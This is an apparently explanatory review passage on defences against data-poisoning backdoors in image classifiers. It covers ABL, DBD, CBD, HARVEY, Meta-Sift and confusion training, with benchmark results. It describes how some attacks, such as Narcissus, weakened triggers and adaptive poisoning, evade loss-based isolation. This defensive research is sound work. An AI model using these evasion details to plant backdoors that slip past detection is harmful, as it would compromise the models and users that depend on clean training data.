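|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3.01% | 3.04% | 4.98% | 5.02% |
| Trojan | 3.16% | 3.81% | 16.11% | 29.29% |
| Blended | 8.58% | 16.23% | 27.28% | 62.28% |
| Dynamic | 13.36% | 18.46% | 25.74% | 69.36% |

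When half the dataset was poisoned, 500 isolated images were enough to weaken all four backdoors considerably. At 70% poisoning, ABL failed against the Blended and Dynamic attacks, though Li and colleagues point out that nobody should train on such a dataset.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues kept ABL's isolation step but replaced the unlearning step with other ways of treating the isolated images. They used the BadNets attack at a 10% poisoning rate. Because most of the alternatives need a large isolated set, they ran the comparison with 20% of the images isolated as well as with 1%.

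| Treatment after isolation | ASR, 20% isolated | Clean accuracy, 20% isolated | ASR, 1% isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the labels of isolated images | 30.23% | 83.76% | 99.98% |
| Relabel them with a new model trained on the rest | 21.26% | 84.38% | 100% |
| Discard them and fine-tune the last layer | 22.33% | 77.65% | 100% |
| Discard them and retrain from scratch | 11.21% | 86.02% | 100% |
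| ABL's gradient ascent | 3.04% | 86.11% | 3.04% |

When only 1% of the training data is isolated, retraining from scratch on the rest does not remove the backdoor, because about 4,500 poisoned images remain. Gradient ascent is the only treatment in the table that can use a small sample of poisoned images to counter the effect of the others.

The comparison at 20% is less informative because ABL's figures probably come from a single run at 1%. Its ASR and clean accuracy are identical in both settings and match its main result at 1%. Once the isolated set was large, retraining from scratch came within about eight percentage points of ABL's ASR, and it does not risk damaging the model through gradient ascent.

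The unlearning step can also work without the isolation step. Li and colleagues combined it with 500 clean images and Neural Cleanse, a method that reconstructs a likely trigger from a trained model. This reduced the ASR from 100% to 0.12% for BadNets and 1.17% for Blended. The Blended result is much lower than ABL's usual 16.23%, which suggests that imperfect isolation caused at least part of ABL's difficulty with that attack.

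Later tests by others broadly support the reduction in ASR but show a larger loss of accuracy. Chen, Wu and Zhou (2023), in *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense*, ran ABL against nine attacks on CIFAR-10 with the larger ResNet-18 network, mostly at a 5% poisoning rate. The average ASR fell from 98.91% to 2.70%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.04% to 89.41%. On a subset of ImageNet, ABL was again weakest against Blended, leaving an ASR of 21.41%, almost the same as Li and colleagues had measured on their own ImageNet subset. Zhao and Wressnegger found less consistent protection on CIFAR-10, including an ASR of 55.81% for WaNet on ResNet-18.

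### Does a model always learn the poison first?

The early drop in loss does occur with common attacks. Using the same small network as Li and colleagues, *DLP* (2024) reported higher accuracy on poisoned training images than on clean ones early in training, for both BadNets and a clean-label attack.

But a model can also learn the clean images first. Guo, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, compared a strong backdoor with one that an attacker had deliberately made harder to learn. The model fitted the poisoned images first when the backdoor was strong, but fitted the clean images first when it was weakened. They expect the same problem with small triggers and low poisoning rates. In these cases, isolating the images with the lowest loss would select mainly clean ones.

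*Narcissus* (2022) tested ABL against the clean-label attack it introduced, and ABL failed completely. The tests poisoned 25 or 250 CIFAR-10 images and used ABL's original threshold and isolation rate.

| Poisoned images in the dataset | Poisoned images among the 500 isolated | ASR after ABL | Clean accuracy before and after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 89.37%, 85.46% |
| 25 | 0 | 98.47% | 89.54%, 83.27% |
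| 250 | 3 | 100% | 89.41%, 75.31% |

The test used only 25 poisoned images, so 475 of the 500 isolated images would have been clean even with a perfect ranking. But the poisoned images had losses similar to those of clean images, and 497 of the isolated images did not belong to the target class. The ascent therefore mostly made the model worse at recognising ordinary pictures.

This experiment combines a very low poisoning rate with an unusual trigger, so it is unclear which of them defeated ABL. ABL worked at a 1% rate in the original tests, where it reduced the ASR to almost zero for two other clean-label attacks, SIG and the label-consistent attack. However, those attacks were fairly weak at that rate, with ASRs of 62.13% and 54.39% before the defence.

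The poisoning rate matters for other attacks too. *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image* (2023) tested detection at rates from 1% to 10% and found ABL, activation clustering and spectral signatures "quite sensitive" to the rate. Most of the attacks still had an attack success rate of at least 90% when only 1% of the data was poisoned.

Chen and colleagues, who developed the PIPD method described below, found that ABL reduced the ASR of Adaptive-Patch from 96.46% to 4.77% at a poisoning rate of 5%. The same attack had almost entirely evaded four feature-based detectors at a rate of 0.3%. An attack that is hard to detect from a model's features can therefore still be detectable from the loss, at least at higher poisoning rates.

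The early-loss signal also depends on how the defender trains. Many people start with a pre-trained encoder, a network that already turns pictures into useful features, and train only a small classifier on top. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Transfer Learning*, found that with this approach the difference in learning speed between clean and poisoned images varies with the attack and with whether the attacker poisoned the encoder, the new dataset or both. This is probably because clean images are no longer hard to learn when the encoder can already recognise their contents.

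Li and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker might keep the loss on poisoned images high, but knew of no way to do so without controlling the training. Results from Guo and colleagues and the Narcissus tests show that an attacker can weaken the loss signal by changing only the data.

### What happens to a clean dataset?

ABL isolates 1% of the training data whether or not any of the data is poisoned. In clean CIFAR-10, this is 500 ordinary images, and the second stage trains the model to misclassify them. A defender who does not know whether the data is poisoned needs to know how much this harms the model's performance.

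Anti-Backdoor Learning reduced clean accuracy slightly in the original tests, by 0.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 1.5 on traffic signs and 1.6 on the ImageNet subset. In the Narcissus experiment, which used the same type of network, unlearning reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.9 points.

In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) measured a much larger loss of accuracy using BackdoorBench, a public collection of attacks and defences. The software does not accept a poisoning rate of zero, so they poisoned ten of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and kept only models with an ASR below 5%. These models were clean for practical purposes and had an average accuracy of 93.71%. ABL lowered this by an average of 33.2 points over eleven runs, while the seven other defences tested lowered it by between 0.13 and 5.70 points.

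When the dataset contained a full BadNets attack, ABL removed the backdoor in all eleven runs and lowered accuracy by only about 9 points. The difference fits how ABL works, because real poison means that gradient ascent can remove a backdoor instead of ordinary knowledge. Xu and colleagues repeated the test with other attacks' settings and judged that ABL had destroyed 41 of 50 practically clean models.

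Different settings may explain some of the gap between a loss of 0.7 points and one of 33 points. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) found that the unlearning rate in ABL's official code was too high and significantly reduced accuracy on clean data. Its experiments used a lower rate of 0.0001, the value given by Li and colleagues. Xu and colleagues also used a different and larger network. The result still matters to anyone who runs ABL as the benchmark supplies it, because the isolation step doesn't warn users when a dataset is clean.

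### Methods that keep the loss signal

Several later methods accept that poisoned images often have a low loss but treat this as a starting point. Progressive Isolation of Poisoned Data (PIPD), by Chen and colleagues, uses ABL's first-stage loss and then refines the result in several rounds:

1. Take the 1% of images with the lowest loss as suspects and the 20% with the highest loss as probably clean.
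2. For each channel of the network, meaning the output of one filter, calculate the normal range among the probably clean images as their mean plus three standard deviations.
3. Find the channels in which the strongest response from any suspect exceeds this range by the most.
4. Add up every image's responses in those channels and divide the whole dataset into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group.
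5. Add the low-scoring group to the probably clean images and repeat from step 2.

The repetition is important. In a test with 20% of the data poisoned, the BadNets attack success rate was 99.81% for the model trained after one round and 0.54% for the model trained after two.

PIPD tolerates many clean images among its suspects because it uses the group's strongest response instead of the average. When Chen and colleagues filled 80% of the suspect group with clean images, the method still found at least 99.7% of the poison in each of five attacks, with a false-positive rate of no more than 0.62%. But the group must contain some poison. ABL's 500 isolated images included none of the 25 poisoned images from the Narcissus attack, so a similar first step would leave PIPD with no poison to work from.

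PIPD also changes the unlearning step, raising the loss on a suspicious image only while the model still predicts that image's suspicious label. Chen and colleagues compared this rule with ABL's unlearning on the same isolated images. As the ASR fell, clean accuracy dropped sharply under ABL's unlearning but stayed high under PIPD's. In their main CIFAR-10 tests, PIPD had an average ASR of 0.43% and a clean accuracy of 94.50%, compared with 2.70% and 89.41% for ABL. Chen and colleagues assume that the defender knows the dataset contains poison, so these results do not show how PIPD would handle a clean dataset.

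Other successors change how they use the loss:

- **ASD** adds ten trusted images per class and a second model to distinguish poisoned images from clean ones that are merely hard to learn.
- **ESTI** sets its cut-off from the distribution of losses in the data, as *TimeGuard* (2026) explains, and then trains a separate "trap" model on the suspected poison. It also needs a small clean set.
- **CBD** stops training one model early, so that it captures mainly the backdoor, and then trains a second model to share as little information with it as possible. The right stopping point varies between attacks, according to *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, so the defender still has a sensitive setting to choose.
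- **A-ABL** combines dataset splitting with adversarial training, which the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) presents as a way to resist both backdoors and small malicious changes to test images.

Guo and colleagues designed their method, PGRL, to work whether the model learns the clean images or the poisoned ones first. When the model learns clean images first, its predictions can reveal wrong labels, so PGRL trains only on images whose labels agree with a prediction based on trusted examples. When the model learns the poison first, those predictions are unreliable, but the poisoned images tend to lie far from the trusted ones in the model's feature space, and PGRL unlearns them. With ten trusted images per class, PGRL kept clean accuracy above 90% and the ASR below 10% on three benchmark attacks. Each earlier method in the comparison had an ASR above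 60% on at least one of these attacks.

Zhao and Wressnegger argue that no fixed loss threshold can split a dataset precisely, because some clean images always end up with losses as low as those of the poisoned ones. Their method, HARVEY, keeps ABL's first-stage loss but uses it to train a deliberately backdoored model. A threshold of 0.01 keeps this model from overfitting the clean images among the suspicious ones.

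## Can a dataset be split without any clean examples?

ABL unlearns the backdoor, but a defender who would rather train an ordinary model has to sort the whole dataset accurately. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*, which introduced ASD, treats training-time defences in general as ways of dividing a poisoned dataset into two pools. Without the trusted images that ASD uses, a defender has to rely on some general difference between clean and poisoned data.

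### Learning features without labels

A backdoor links a trigger to a label, so a network that never sees the labels cannot learn the link. Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, built their method, DBD, on this idea:

1. Remove all the labels and train the network's feature layers by self-supervised learning, in which the network learns to give similar features to altered copies of the same picture. The alterations also damage many triggers.
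2. Freeze those layers and train the final layers on all the images with their labels.
3. Keep the labels of the half of the images with the lowest loss, remove the other labels, and fine-tune the whole network on both halves.

After the first step, a patched frog image should have much the same features as any other frog image. Its "airplane" label then looks like a mistake, and the image has a high loss. This reverses the rule in ABL, where a low loss is the sign of poison.

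In their own tests with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues measured an ASR below 2% for all four attacks, while clean accuracy fell by two to five points. The defence depended on the label-free features, since the ASR was at least 98.4% when ordinary features replaced them. The team also optimised a trigger to keep poisoned images together even in label-free features, and its ASR was 99.70% without a defence and 1.02% with DBD.

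Later tests of DBD gave conflicting results. *Training with More Confidence* (2022), which introduced a competing defence, reports an ASR between 0.95% and 1.96% for DBD across six attacks on CIFAR-10. Zhao and Wressnegger ran DBD with its default settings at a 10% poisoning rate and measured an ASR between 14.65% and 100% on ResNet-18. On Tiny ImageNet (100,000 training images in 200 classes), the ASR was 100% for all six of their attacks. The higher poisoning rate probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because Huang and colleagues reported success at rates of up to 20%.

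### How a "clean" half can be 20% poisoned

DBD always keeps the labels of half the data, however much of it is poisoned. Suppose the poisoning rate is 10% and DBD puts a share *r* of the poison in the suspect half. The poisoned share of the other half is then:

0.10 × (1 − *r*) ÷ 0.50 = 20% × (1 − *r*)

If 10% of a dataset is poisoned and the dataset is split in half, the half labeled clean will contain no poison if the split is perfect, about 10% if it is random, and 20% if every poisoned image ends up there. DBD came close to this worst case against a patch attack on Tiny ImageNet. It put only 0.45% of the poisoned images in the suspect half, so about 9,955 of the 50,000 images it labeled clean were poisoned.

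That is much worse than chance, so the poisoned images had some of the lowest losses in the dataset. Zhao and Wressnegger attribute this to the difficulty of learning clean features from such varied pictures. If the label-free features retain some trace of the trigger, the final layers can probably use it to fit the poisoned images quickly, while many clean images remain hard to fit. Zhao and Wressnegger also point out that some poisoned images already belonged to the target class. A patched airplane has the features of an airplane and the correct label, so DBD has no basis for flagging it.

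DBD removes the labels from a fixed half of the training set, which wastes clean labels even when the split works. On CIFAR-10 with 5,000 poisoned images, it removes the labels from 25,000 images, so its precision cannot exceed 20%.

### Measuring how features move

In *Effective Backdoor Defense by Exploiting Sensitivity of Poisoned Samples*, Chen, Wu and Wang (2022) present D-ST, a method based on the tendency of a trigger to dominate a poisoned image's features. Rotating the image can disrupt the trigger, which changes the features more than rotation would change those of a clean image. D-ST ranks images by the size of this change. With the settings that Zhao and Wressnegger used, it treats the most stable 20% as clean, the least stable 5% as poisoned and the rest as uncertain, then trains the feature layers on all three groups and fits a classifier on top. Chen, Wu and Wang report better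 results than earlier defences against eight types of attack. In the re-test on ResNet-18, D-ST kept the ASR below 1% for three of six attacks, but WaNet reached 99.72%. On the smaller WideResNet-16-1, five of the six attacks had an ASR above 98%.

### Training a backdoored model on purpose

DBD and D-ST both depend on recognising clean images. Causality-inspired Backdoor Defense (CBD) instead begins by capturing the backdoor. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Defense via Deconfounded Representation Learning*, train a model for about five epochs, by which time its loss on poisoned images is almost zero but it has not yet fitted the clean ones. They freeze this backdoored model and train a clean model alongside it, giving each image the weight:

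*w* = loss under the backdoored model ÷ (loss under the backdoored model + loss under the clean model)

If both models have a loss of 1 on an ordinary picture of a frog, the picture's weight is 0.5. On a patched picture, the backdoored model might have a loss of 0.01 and the clean model a loss of 1, which gives a weight of about 0.01. The patched picture then has about a fiftieth as much influence on training as the ordinary one. CBD therefore works without sorting the images into poisoned and clean.

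CBD also discourages the clean model from using the same information as the backdoored one. It trains a small extra network to detect whether two sets of features, one from each model, come from the same image. It trains the clean model to make this impossible, which pushes the two sets towards statistical independence. Zhang, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the backdoored model may also have learned something useful about ordinary pictures, which the clean model would then lose.

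In its original tests, CBD reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) to around 1% across six attacks. Zhao and Wressnegger confirmed this for some attacks on ResNet-18 but measured 32.73% for WaNet and 69.10% for IAB, whose trigger changes from image to image. *Secure Transfer Learning*, by Zhang and colleagues, a different team from CBD's, tested the method on models with pre-trained encoders. Training the backdoored model for longer reduced both the ASR and the clean accuracy, a sign that the backdoor and the ordinary features were entangled.

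In *Mellivora Capensis*, Pu, Chen and colleagues (2024) combine a backdoored model with a test of stability. Their method, MeCa, covers a random patch of each image with noise designed to change the prediction, and measures how far the prediction moves. They expect predictions for poisoned images to move less. D-ST relies on the opposite assumption, but it uses disturbances such as rotation, which alter the trigger itself, whereas MeCa's random patch may miss it.

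In each round, MeCa unlearns some of the images whose predictions changed most, which are probably clean, while training on the rest. The model gradually loses the ability to classify clean images but keeps the backdoor. At the end, MeCa counts every image this model gets wrong as clean and trains a new model on those images.

Across eight attacks that each poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10, Pu and colleagues report an average ASR of 0.33% after their defence, with accuracy falling from 85.81% to 84.29%. On unpoisoned data, accuracy fell from 87.86% to 86.04%. The undefended ResNet-18 models were unusually weak, with accuracies between 82% and 92%, compared with about 94% in most other papers. One of the attacks, Adaptive-Patch, was also weak, with an ASR of only 37.30% before the defence. Their supporting theorem applies to a dataset with almost as many poisoned images as clean ones, which is far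 from the usual case.

### The four stages of HARVEY

Zhao and Wressnegger argue that a good model of the backdoor is much easier to get than a good model of clean data. The backdoor is a single rule, whereas some clean images still have a high loss after long training. A defender looking for clean images can mistake these for poison.

Mistakes in choosing the training images also do less harm when the aim is to learn the backdoor. A model trained on equal numbers of poisoned and clean images still learns the backdoor, so it is still useful for finding poison. But a reference model meant to be clean may learn the backdoor if a hundred poisoned images slip into its training data.

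HARVEY has four stages:

1. Train a model on the whole dataset for 20 epochs. Mark the half of the images with the lowest loss as suspect and the other half as clean.
2. Start a new model and train it on the backdoor for 20 rounds. In each round, train on the suspect images for ten epochs with ABL's reversing loss. Next, spend one epoch raising the loss on images marked clean, but only those that the model still classifies according to their labels. Use the resulting model to divide the whole dataset again, and take the half of the suspects with the lowest loss into the next round.
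3. Check the final suspects with the model saved after the first round, and return those with a high loss to the clean set.
4. Discard the remaining suspects and train an ordinary model from scratch on the clean set.

The first stage needs only a rough split. If 10% of the data is poisoned and all of it falls in the low-loss half, 20% of the suspects are poisoned. Each round of the second stage can concentrate the poison further. HARVEY also adds low-loss images from any class that has almost disappeared from the suspects, so that every class keeps at least 1% of its original number of images.

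The third stage corrects a side effect of the second. By the last round, the model is so biased towards the target class that it confidently labels real airplanes "airplane" too, so most of them end up among the suspects. HARVEY can recover many of these airplanes using the model from the first round, which is less biased and still has a high loss on them. When Zhao and Wressnegger used a model from the ninth round instead, the final accuracy was lower.

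Unlearning the clean images also matters. Without it, the final model's accuracy on four attacks fell from about 93% to between 80.89% and 88.12%.

### Where to draw the line

HARVEY divides the data with a loss called reverse cross-entropy. Ordinary cross-entropy is −Σ *q*(*k*) log *p*(*k*), where *p*(*k*) is the probability the model gives class *k*, and *q*(*k*) is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for every other class. The reverse version exchanges *p* and *q*:

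reverse cross-entropy = −Σ *p*(*k*) log *q*(*k*)

The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the calculation replaces each zero in *q* with a tiny number ε. Let *C* = −log ε. The labelled class contributes nothing because log 1 = 0, and every other class contributes *C* × *p*(*k*). If *p* is the probability of the labelled class, the probabilities of the others add up to 1 − *p*, which gives:

reverse cross-entropy = *C*(1 − *p*)

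The loss is *C*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability the backdoored model gives to an image's label. It ranges from 0, when *p* is 1, to *C*, when *p* is 0. HARVEY sets its threshold halfway between them, at *C*/2. An image is therefore suspect when *C*(1 − *p*) < *C*/2, which simplifies to *p* > 1/2.

Since *C* cancels out, the value of ε should not matter. However, the paper gives ε as 10⁻⁵ and the threshold as 4.6052, which is *C*/2 only when ε is 10⁻⁴. If the experiments used both values, the dividing line was a probability of 60%.

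Zhao and Wressnegger say reverse cross-entropy separates poisoned images from clean ones better than ordinary cross-entropy does. But for any given model, both losses fall as the probability assigned to an image's label rises, so they rank the images in the same order. The reverse loss does offer an obvious threshold. When Zhao and Wressnegger switched to ordinary cross-entropy with a threshold of 5.0, accuracy under the Blended attack fell from 93.37% to 87.82%. But a cross-entropy of 5.0 corresponds to a probability of only 0.7%, so this version discarded clean images even when the backdoored model assigned their labels a very low probability. A threshold of 0.69 would correspond to a probability of one half, as in HARVEY.

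### How HARVEY compares with the other methods

Zhao and Wressnegger tested HARVEY against the four other defences that need no clean data. The attacks poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, except for the label-consistent attack, which altered half of the target class. The results here are for ResNet-18, with the ASR in per cent for each attack.

| | ABL | DBD | D-ST | CBD | HARVEY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
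| BadNets | 0.37 | 14.65 | 0.01 | 1.48 | 0.56 |
| Trojan | 1.24 | 99.99 | 0.22 | 1.92 | 0.93 |
| Blended | 6.59 | 99.91 | 55.48 | 5.77 | 0.58 |
| Label-consistent | 0.84 | 100.00 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| IAB | 6.32 | 83.23 | 22.00 | 69.10 | 0.77 |
| WaNet | 55.81 | 15.27 | 99.72 | 32.73 | 1.22 |
| Average clean accuracy (%) | 88.6 | 91.8 | 92.5 | 89.9 | 93.5 |
| Training time (hours) | 0.56 | 19.25 | 1.76 | 0.60 | 0.95 |

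The accuracy row averages the results for these six attacks. It differs slightly from the averages printed in the paper, which do not match the paper's own rows. Without a defence, the average accuracy was 93.8% and training took 0.52 hours. The paper describes HARVEY as slightly faster than ABL and CBD, but in its timings HARVEY took more than 50% longer.

Only HARVEY kept the ASR below 2% on all six attacks, though other methods did slightly better on some of them. It also stayed below 2% on WideResNet-16-1, and its highest ASR on Tiny ImageNet was 0.48%. ABL and D-ST failed against Blended on Tiny ImageNet, with ASRs of 99.99% and 97.63%.

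All of HARVEY's figures come from its own developers, who also chose how to run the competing methods. They helped ABL by trying six loss thresholds for each attack and keeping the best result, which a real defender could not do without knowing the attack. When Pu and colleagues ran ABL with one fixed threshold for every attack, its average ASR on CIFAR-10 was 28.72% across the five ordinary attacks.

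Three of the methods explicitly split the dataset, and Zhao and Wressnegger compared these splits with the true labels. The figures are averages over the six attacks on CIFAR-10.

| Method and network | Detection rate | Precision | Poison left in the "clean" set |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBD, WideResNet-16-1 | 66.37% | 13.27% | 6.73% |
| DBD, ResNet-18 | 60.23% | 12.05% | 7.95% |
| D-ST, WideResNet-16-1 | 39.22% | 11.18% | 7.05% |
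| D-ST, ResNet-18 | 85.16% | 40.07% | 1.69% |
| HARVEY, WideResNet-16-1 | 99.69% | 67.44% | 0.04% |
| HARVEY, ResNet-18 | 99.71% | 65.96% | 0.03% |

Results with a smaller network support the argument for learning the backdoor. D-ST detected less than half as much poison as it did with the larger network, because the smaller one has less capacity for learning ordinary pictures, while HARVEY's detection rate hardly changed.

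HARVEY's precision is much lower than its detection rate. For Blended on ResNet-18, it caught all 5,000 poisoned images with a precision of 69.79%. It must therefore have flagged about 7,160 images (5,000 ÷ 0.6979), including about 2,160 clean ones, or 4.8% of the 45,000 clean images. DBD caught 2,097 of the poisoned images and left the other 2,903 in the half it treated as clean.

Discarding 2,160 clean images reduced accuracy only from 94.01% to 93.37%, but a small overall drop can include a large drop in one class. If many of the discarded images were real airplanes, accuracy on airplanes could fall five points and lower the average over ten classes by only half a point.

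HARVEY also barely reduced accuracy when the training data was clean, which is a clear advantage over ABL. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 reached 93.79% with HARVEY and 93.87% without it.

### What could defeat HARVEY?

HARVEY assumes that the backdoor is the easiest thing in the dataset to learn. Zhao and Wressnegger tested an adaptive attack that breaks this assumption by giving the model a harmless pattern that is just as easy to learn. The attack success rate stayed at or below 2.57% across the six underlying attacks, but clean accuracy fell to between 88.12% and 92.34%, partly because the adaptive attack left fewer original images in the dataset.

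Poison that the model does not learn early would be a more serious problem. HARVEY's first stage uses the same signal as ABL, and ABL isolated almost none of the poisoned images from Narcissus. Zhao and Wressnegger did not test HARVEY against Narcissus, Adaptive-Blend or Adaptive-Patch. If the first suspect half contains no more poison than a random half would, there is little to steer the later rounds toward the backdoor instead of some other easily learned group of images.

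HARVEY is also sensitive to some of its settings. Raising the threshold in the reversing loss from 0.01 to 0.02 caused it to misplace poisoned images, especially those from IAB. Increasing the strength of the unlearning step from 0.01 to 0.015 or more either reduced accuracy or made the split ineffective.

### Extracting a small clean set

Many defences need only a few hundred trusted images, so it may be enough to find a small part of the dataset that is certainly clean. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) first measured how clean that part has to be by adding BadNets images to the reference sets of four backdoor defences.

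| Defence | What the figure measures | Clean reference set | Contaminated reference set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector, which looks for traces of triggers in an image's frequencies | Detection rate | 99.95% | 3.11% (1 of 100 images poisoned) |
| MNTD, which judges whether a whole model has a backdoor | AUROC | 99.92% | 62.78% (10 of 1,000) |
| I-BAU, which removes a backdoor from a model | Remaining ASR | 12.58% | 81.82% (8 of 1,000) |
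| Neural Cleanse, used to remove a backdoor | Remaining ASR | 18.83% | 62.67% (30 of 1,000) |

A single poisoned image made the frequency detector useless. In the two removal methods, the defender adds a reconstructed trigger to reference images and retrains the model to give their correct labels. A poisoned reference image instead trains the model to give the attacker's label when the trigger is present. I-BAU adds the trigger to fewer images than the other method does, so a few poisoned images can outweigh the correctly labeled ones.

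Human inspection did not produce a clean enough set. Zeng and colleagues recruited 48 people from three data-labelling companies to check sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 10% of which were poisoned. The inspectors missed 10.8% of the poisoned images from dirty-label backdoor attacks and more than 86% of those with correct labels. They also rejected 9.13% of the clean images.

Choosing the images with the highest early loss, the reverse of ABL's isolation rule, was also unreliable. When the poisoning consisted of random wrong labels, this rule selected about 4.5 times as many bad images as random choice would have, because mislabelled images are hard to learn and so have high loss.

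Meta-Sift looks for a division of the dataset in which a model trained on one part performs as badly as possible on the other. Let *B* be the part used for training:

choose *B* to maximise the loss on the remaining images, using the model that minimises the loss on *B*

A model trained only on clean images has not learned to associate the patch with "airplane", so it has a high loss on a patched frog with that label. If *B* must contain at least half the data and less than half is poisoned, the best choice of *B* should be clean.

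Trying every division would take far too long. Meta-Sift instead gives each image a weight between 0 and 1, which a small network learns to set from the image's loss. For every batch, the algorithm makes a trial update to the classifier, adjusts the weighting network according to the result, and updates the classifier with the new weights. After an initial pass through the data with all the weights equal, this takes one more pass. Meta-Sift repeats the process several times, tests the images with random crops, rotations, flips and blurring, and averages the weights. It then selects the images with the highest average weight in each class.

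Zeng and colleagues extracted 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 under each of twelve attacks, and none of them was poisoned in any of three runs. In several of these attacks, a third of the target class was poisoned, so 100 images chosen at random from that class would have included about 33 poisoned ones. The selected images also worked well in other defences. I-BAU reduced the ASR of BadNets to 10.65% with them, slightly better than with a random clean set. The frequency detector caught 88.54% of BadNets images using the selected images, compared with 89.27% using a clean reference set.

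Zeng and colleagues also tried to evade their own method, Meta-Sift, with two adaptive attacks. One made poisoned images resemble data that a clean model would fit easily, and the other aimed to give them high weights in Meta-Sift. Neither attack placed a poisoned image among the 1,000 that Meta-Sift selected.

The selected images are likely to be clean only if they make up a small part of the data. On traffic signs, Meta-Sift remained accurate against Narcissus when selecting up to about 2,000 images, or 5% of the dataset. That is too few to train a good classifier, but twice as many clean images as Pan and colleagues used to test ASSET.

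## How does ASSET use a small clean set to separate poisoned examples?

With a thousand clean images, a defender using ASSET or confusion training can push a model towards a particular response to ordinary images, then look for images in the suspect dataset that get a different response. Qi and colleagues contrast this approach with detectors such as spectral signatures, which let the attack succeed and then search the trained model for traces of it. Those traces may be faint, or the attacker may have suppressed them, but the attacker does not control how the defender trains.

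### Confusion training

Confusion training, the forerunner of ASSET, tries to ruin a model's knowledge of ordinary pictures while leaving the backdoor alone. It starts from a model trained normally on the suspect dataset, so the backdoor is already in place. Each further training step then combines a batch of suspect images, with the labels they came with, and a batch of clean images with random wrong labels:

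loss = (loss on the suspect batch + 19 × loss on the mislabelled clean batch) ÷ 20

A clean picture of a frog might be labelled "truck" in one step and "ship" in the next. The labels keep changing because a large network would memorise fixed ones. The correct label is never used, which can make the model less accurate than random guessing on ordinary images. The mislabelled images count 19 times as much as the suspect ones, so the suspect data cannot easily restore that accuracy. But nothing in the clean set contradicts the rule that the patch means "airplane".

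After 6,000 of these steps, the model misclassifies most real airplanes but still classifies patched frogs as airplanes. The defender flags every image whose label the model still predicts. Because this test compares predictions with labels, confusion training cannot inspect an unlabelled dataset, although the clean set needs no labels.

Qi and colleagues run six rounds. After each of the first five, they rank the whole dataset by loss and train the next round only on the images with the lowest loss. They keep half of the dataset the first time, then 1/5, 1/25, 1/50 and 1/100. If the 500 poisoned images of the running example always had the lowest loss, they would make up 2% of the training data in the second round, 25% in the fourth and all of it in the sixth. Finally, Qi and colleagues look for classes that seem to contain two groups, much as SCAn does, and flag images only in those classes.

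### What confusion training catches and misses

Qi and colleagues tested eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on traffic signs, mostly at poisoning rates of 2% or less. Confusion training caught at least 94.2% of the poison in each of the twenty tests, with a false-positive rate of 3.5% or lower. After retraining on the remaining images, no attack had an ASR above 4%. On clean data, the method flagged 2.2% of CIFAR-10 images and 3.3% of traffic signs.

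On ImageNet, which has 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes, it caught at least 99.5% of the poison from three attacks at a 1% poisoning rate, and flagged only 0.1% of clean images. Qi and colleagues suggest that the confusion works better here because clean images are harder to memorise in such a large and varied dataset. On a collection of 600,000 software files, some of them malware, it caught at least 99.8% of the poison from two attacks and wrongly flagged 3% of clean files.

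The choice of network matters more. ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 gave stable results on CIFAR-10, but VGG-16 and DenseNet-121 often failed, probably because they are harder to train. The method also needs a model that can fit the poison when it no longer fits ordinary content. Two attacks make this harder, one by making the attacker's label depend on the image's true class and the other by using rotation as the trigger. They reduced the detection rate to 86.6% and 83.6%, but the attack success rate after retraining was only 5.7% and 7.2%.

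Later tests by other teams were less favourable. Yang and colleagues gave confusion training 30 clean images per class. On CIFAR-10 it caught at least 82.7% of the poison in each of ten attacks but none in the other two, Adaptive-Blend and BPP, which reduces the number of colours in an image. The average detection rate was 80.27% on CIFAR-10, 61.95% on CIFAR-100 and 87.00% on Tiny ImageNet.

The small clean set does not fully explain the zero detection rates, because Qi and colleagues had caught 92.7% of Adaptive-Blend images with only 250 clean images, fewer than the 300 that Yang and colleagues used. In the later test, the method missed all 500 poisoned images but flagged 5.57% of the clean ones, or about 2,760. It may have picked out the wrong class, which would make it miss every poisoned image.

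Confusion training has had conflicting results against Narcissus. When Pan and colleagues poisoned 25 images, it caught none of them, while ASSET caught 92%. *SAGE* (2026), which introduces a method for cleaning data by its similarity to verified examples, reports a test with 500 Narcissus images. In that test, confusion training brought the ASR below the new method's 13.1%, though with lower clean accuracy. It probably did better than in the earlier test because more images were poisoned. Against three newer clean-label attacks in the *SAGE* test, confusion training left a higher ASR than the new method.

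### Lowering and raising a loss

ASSET replaces the wrong labels with two opposing training steps. The detector is a separate network whose only job is to score images. Pan and colleagues train it by repeating two steps:

1. Take a batch from the clean set and lower a loss on it by gradient descent.
2. Take a batch from the suspect dataset and raise the loss on it by gradient ascent.

Most of the suspect dataset is clean and resembles the clean set, so the two steps have opposite effects on ordinary images, but not on a patched frog, which resembles nothing in the clean set.

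| | Ordinary images | Poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| Descent on the clean set | Loss falls | Little change |
| Ascent on the suspect data | Loss rises | Loss rises |
| Combined effect | Roughly cancels | Loss ends up high |

In the simplest version, the detector minimises a single quantity:

average loss on the clean set − average loss on the suspect dataset

To work on unlabelled images, ASSET needs a loss that ignores labels. Before a classifier calculates probabilities, it gives each class a raw score, called a logit. The loss is the variance of these scores:

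logit variance = average over the classes of (score − mean score)²

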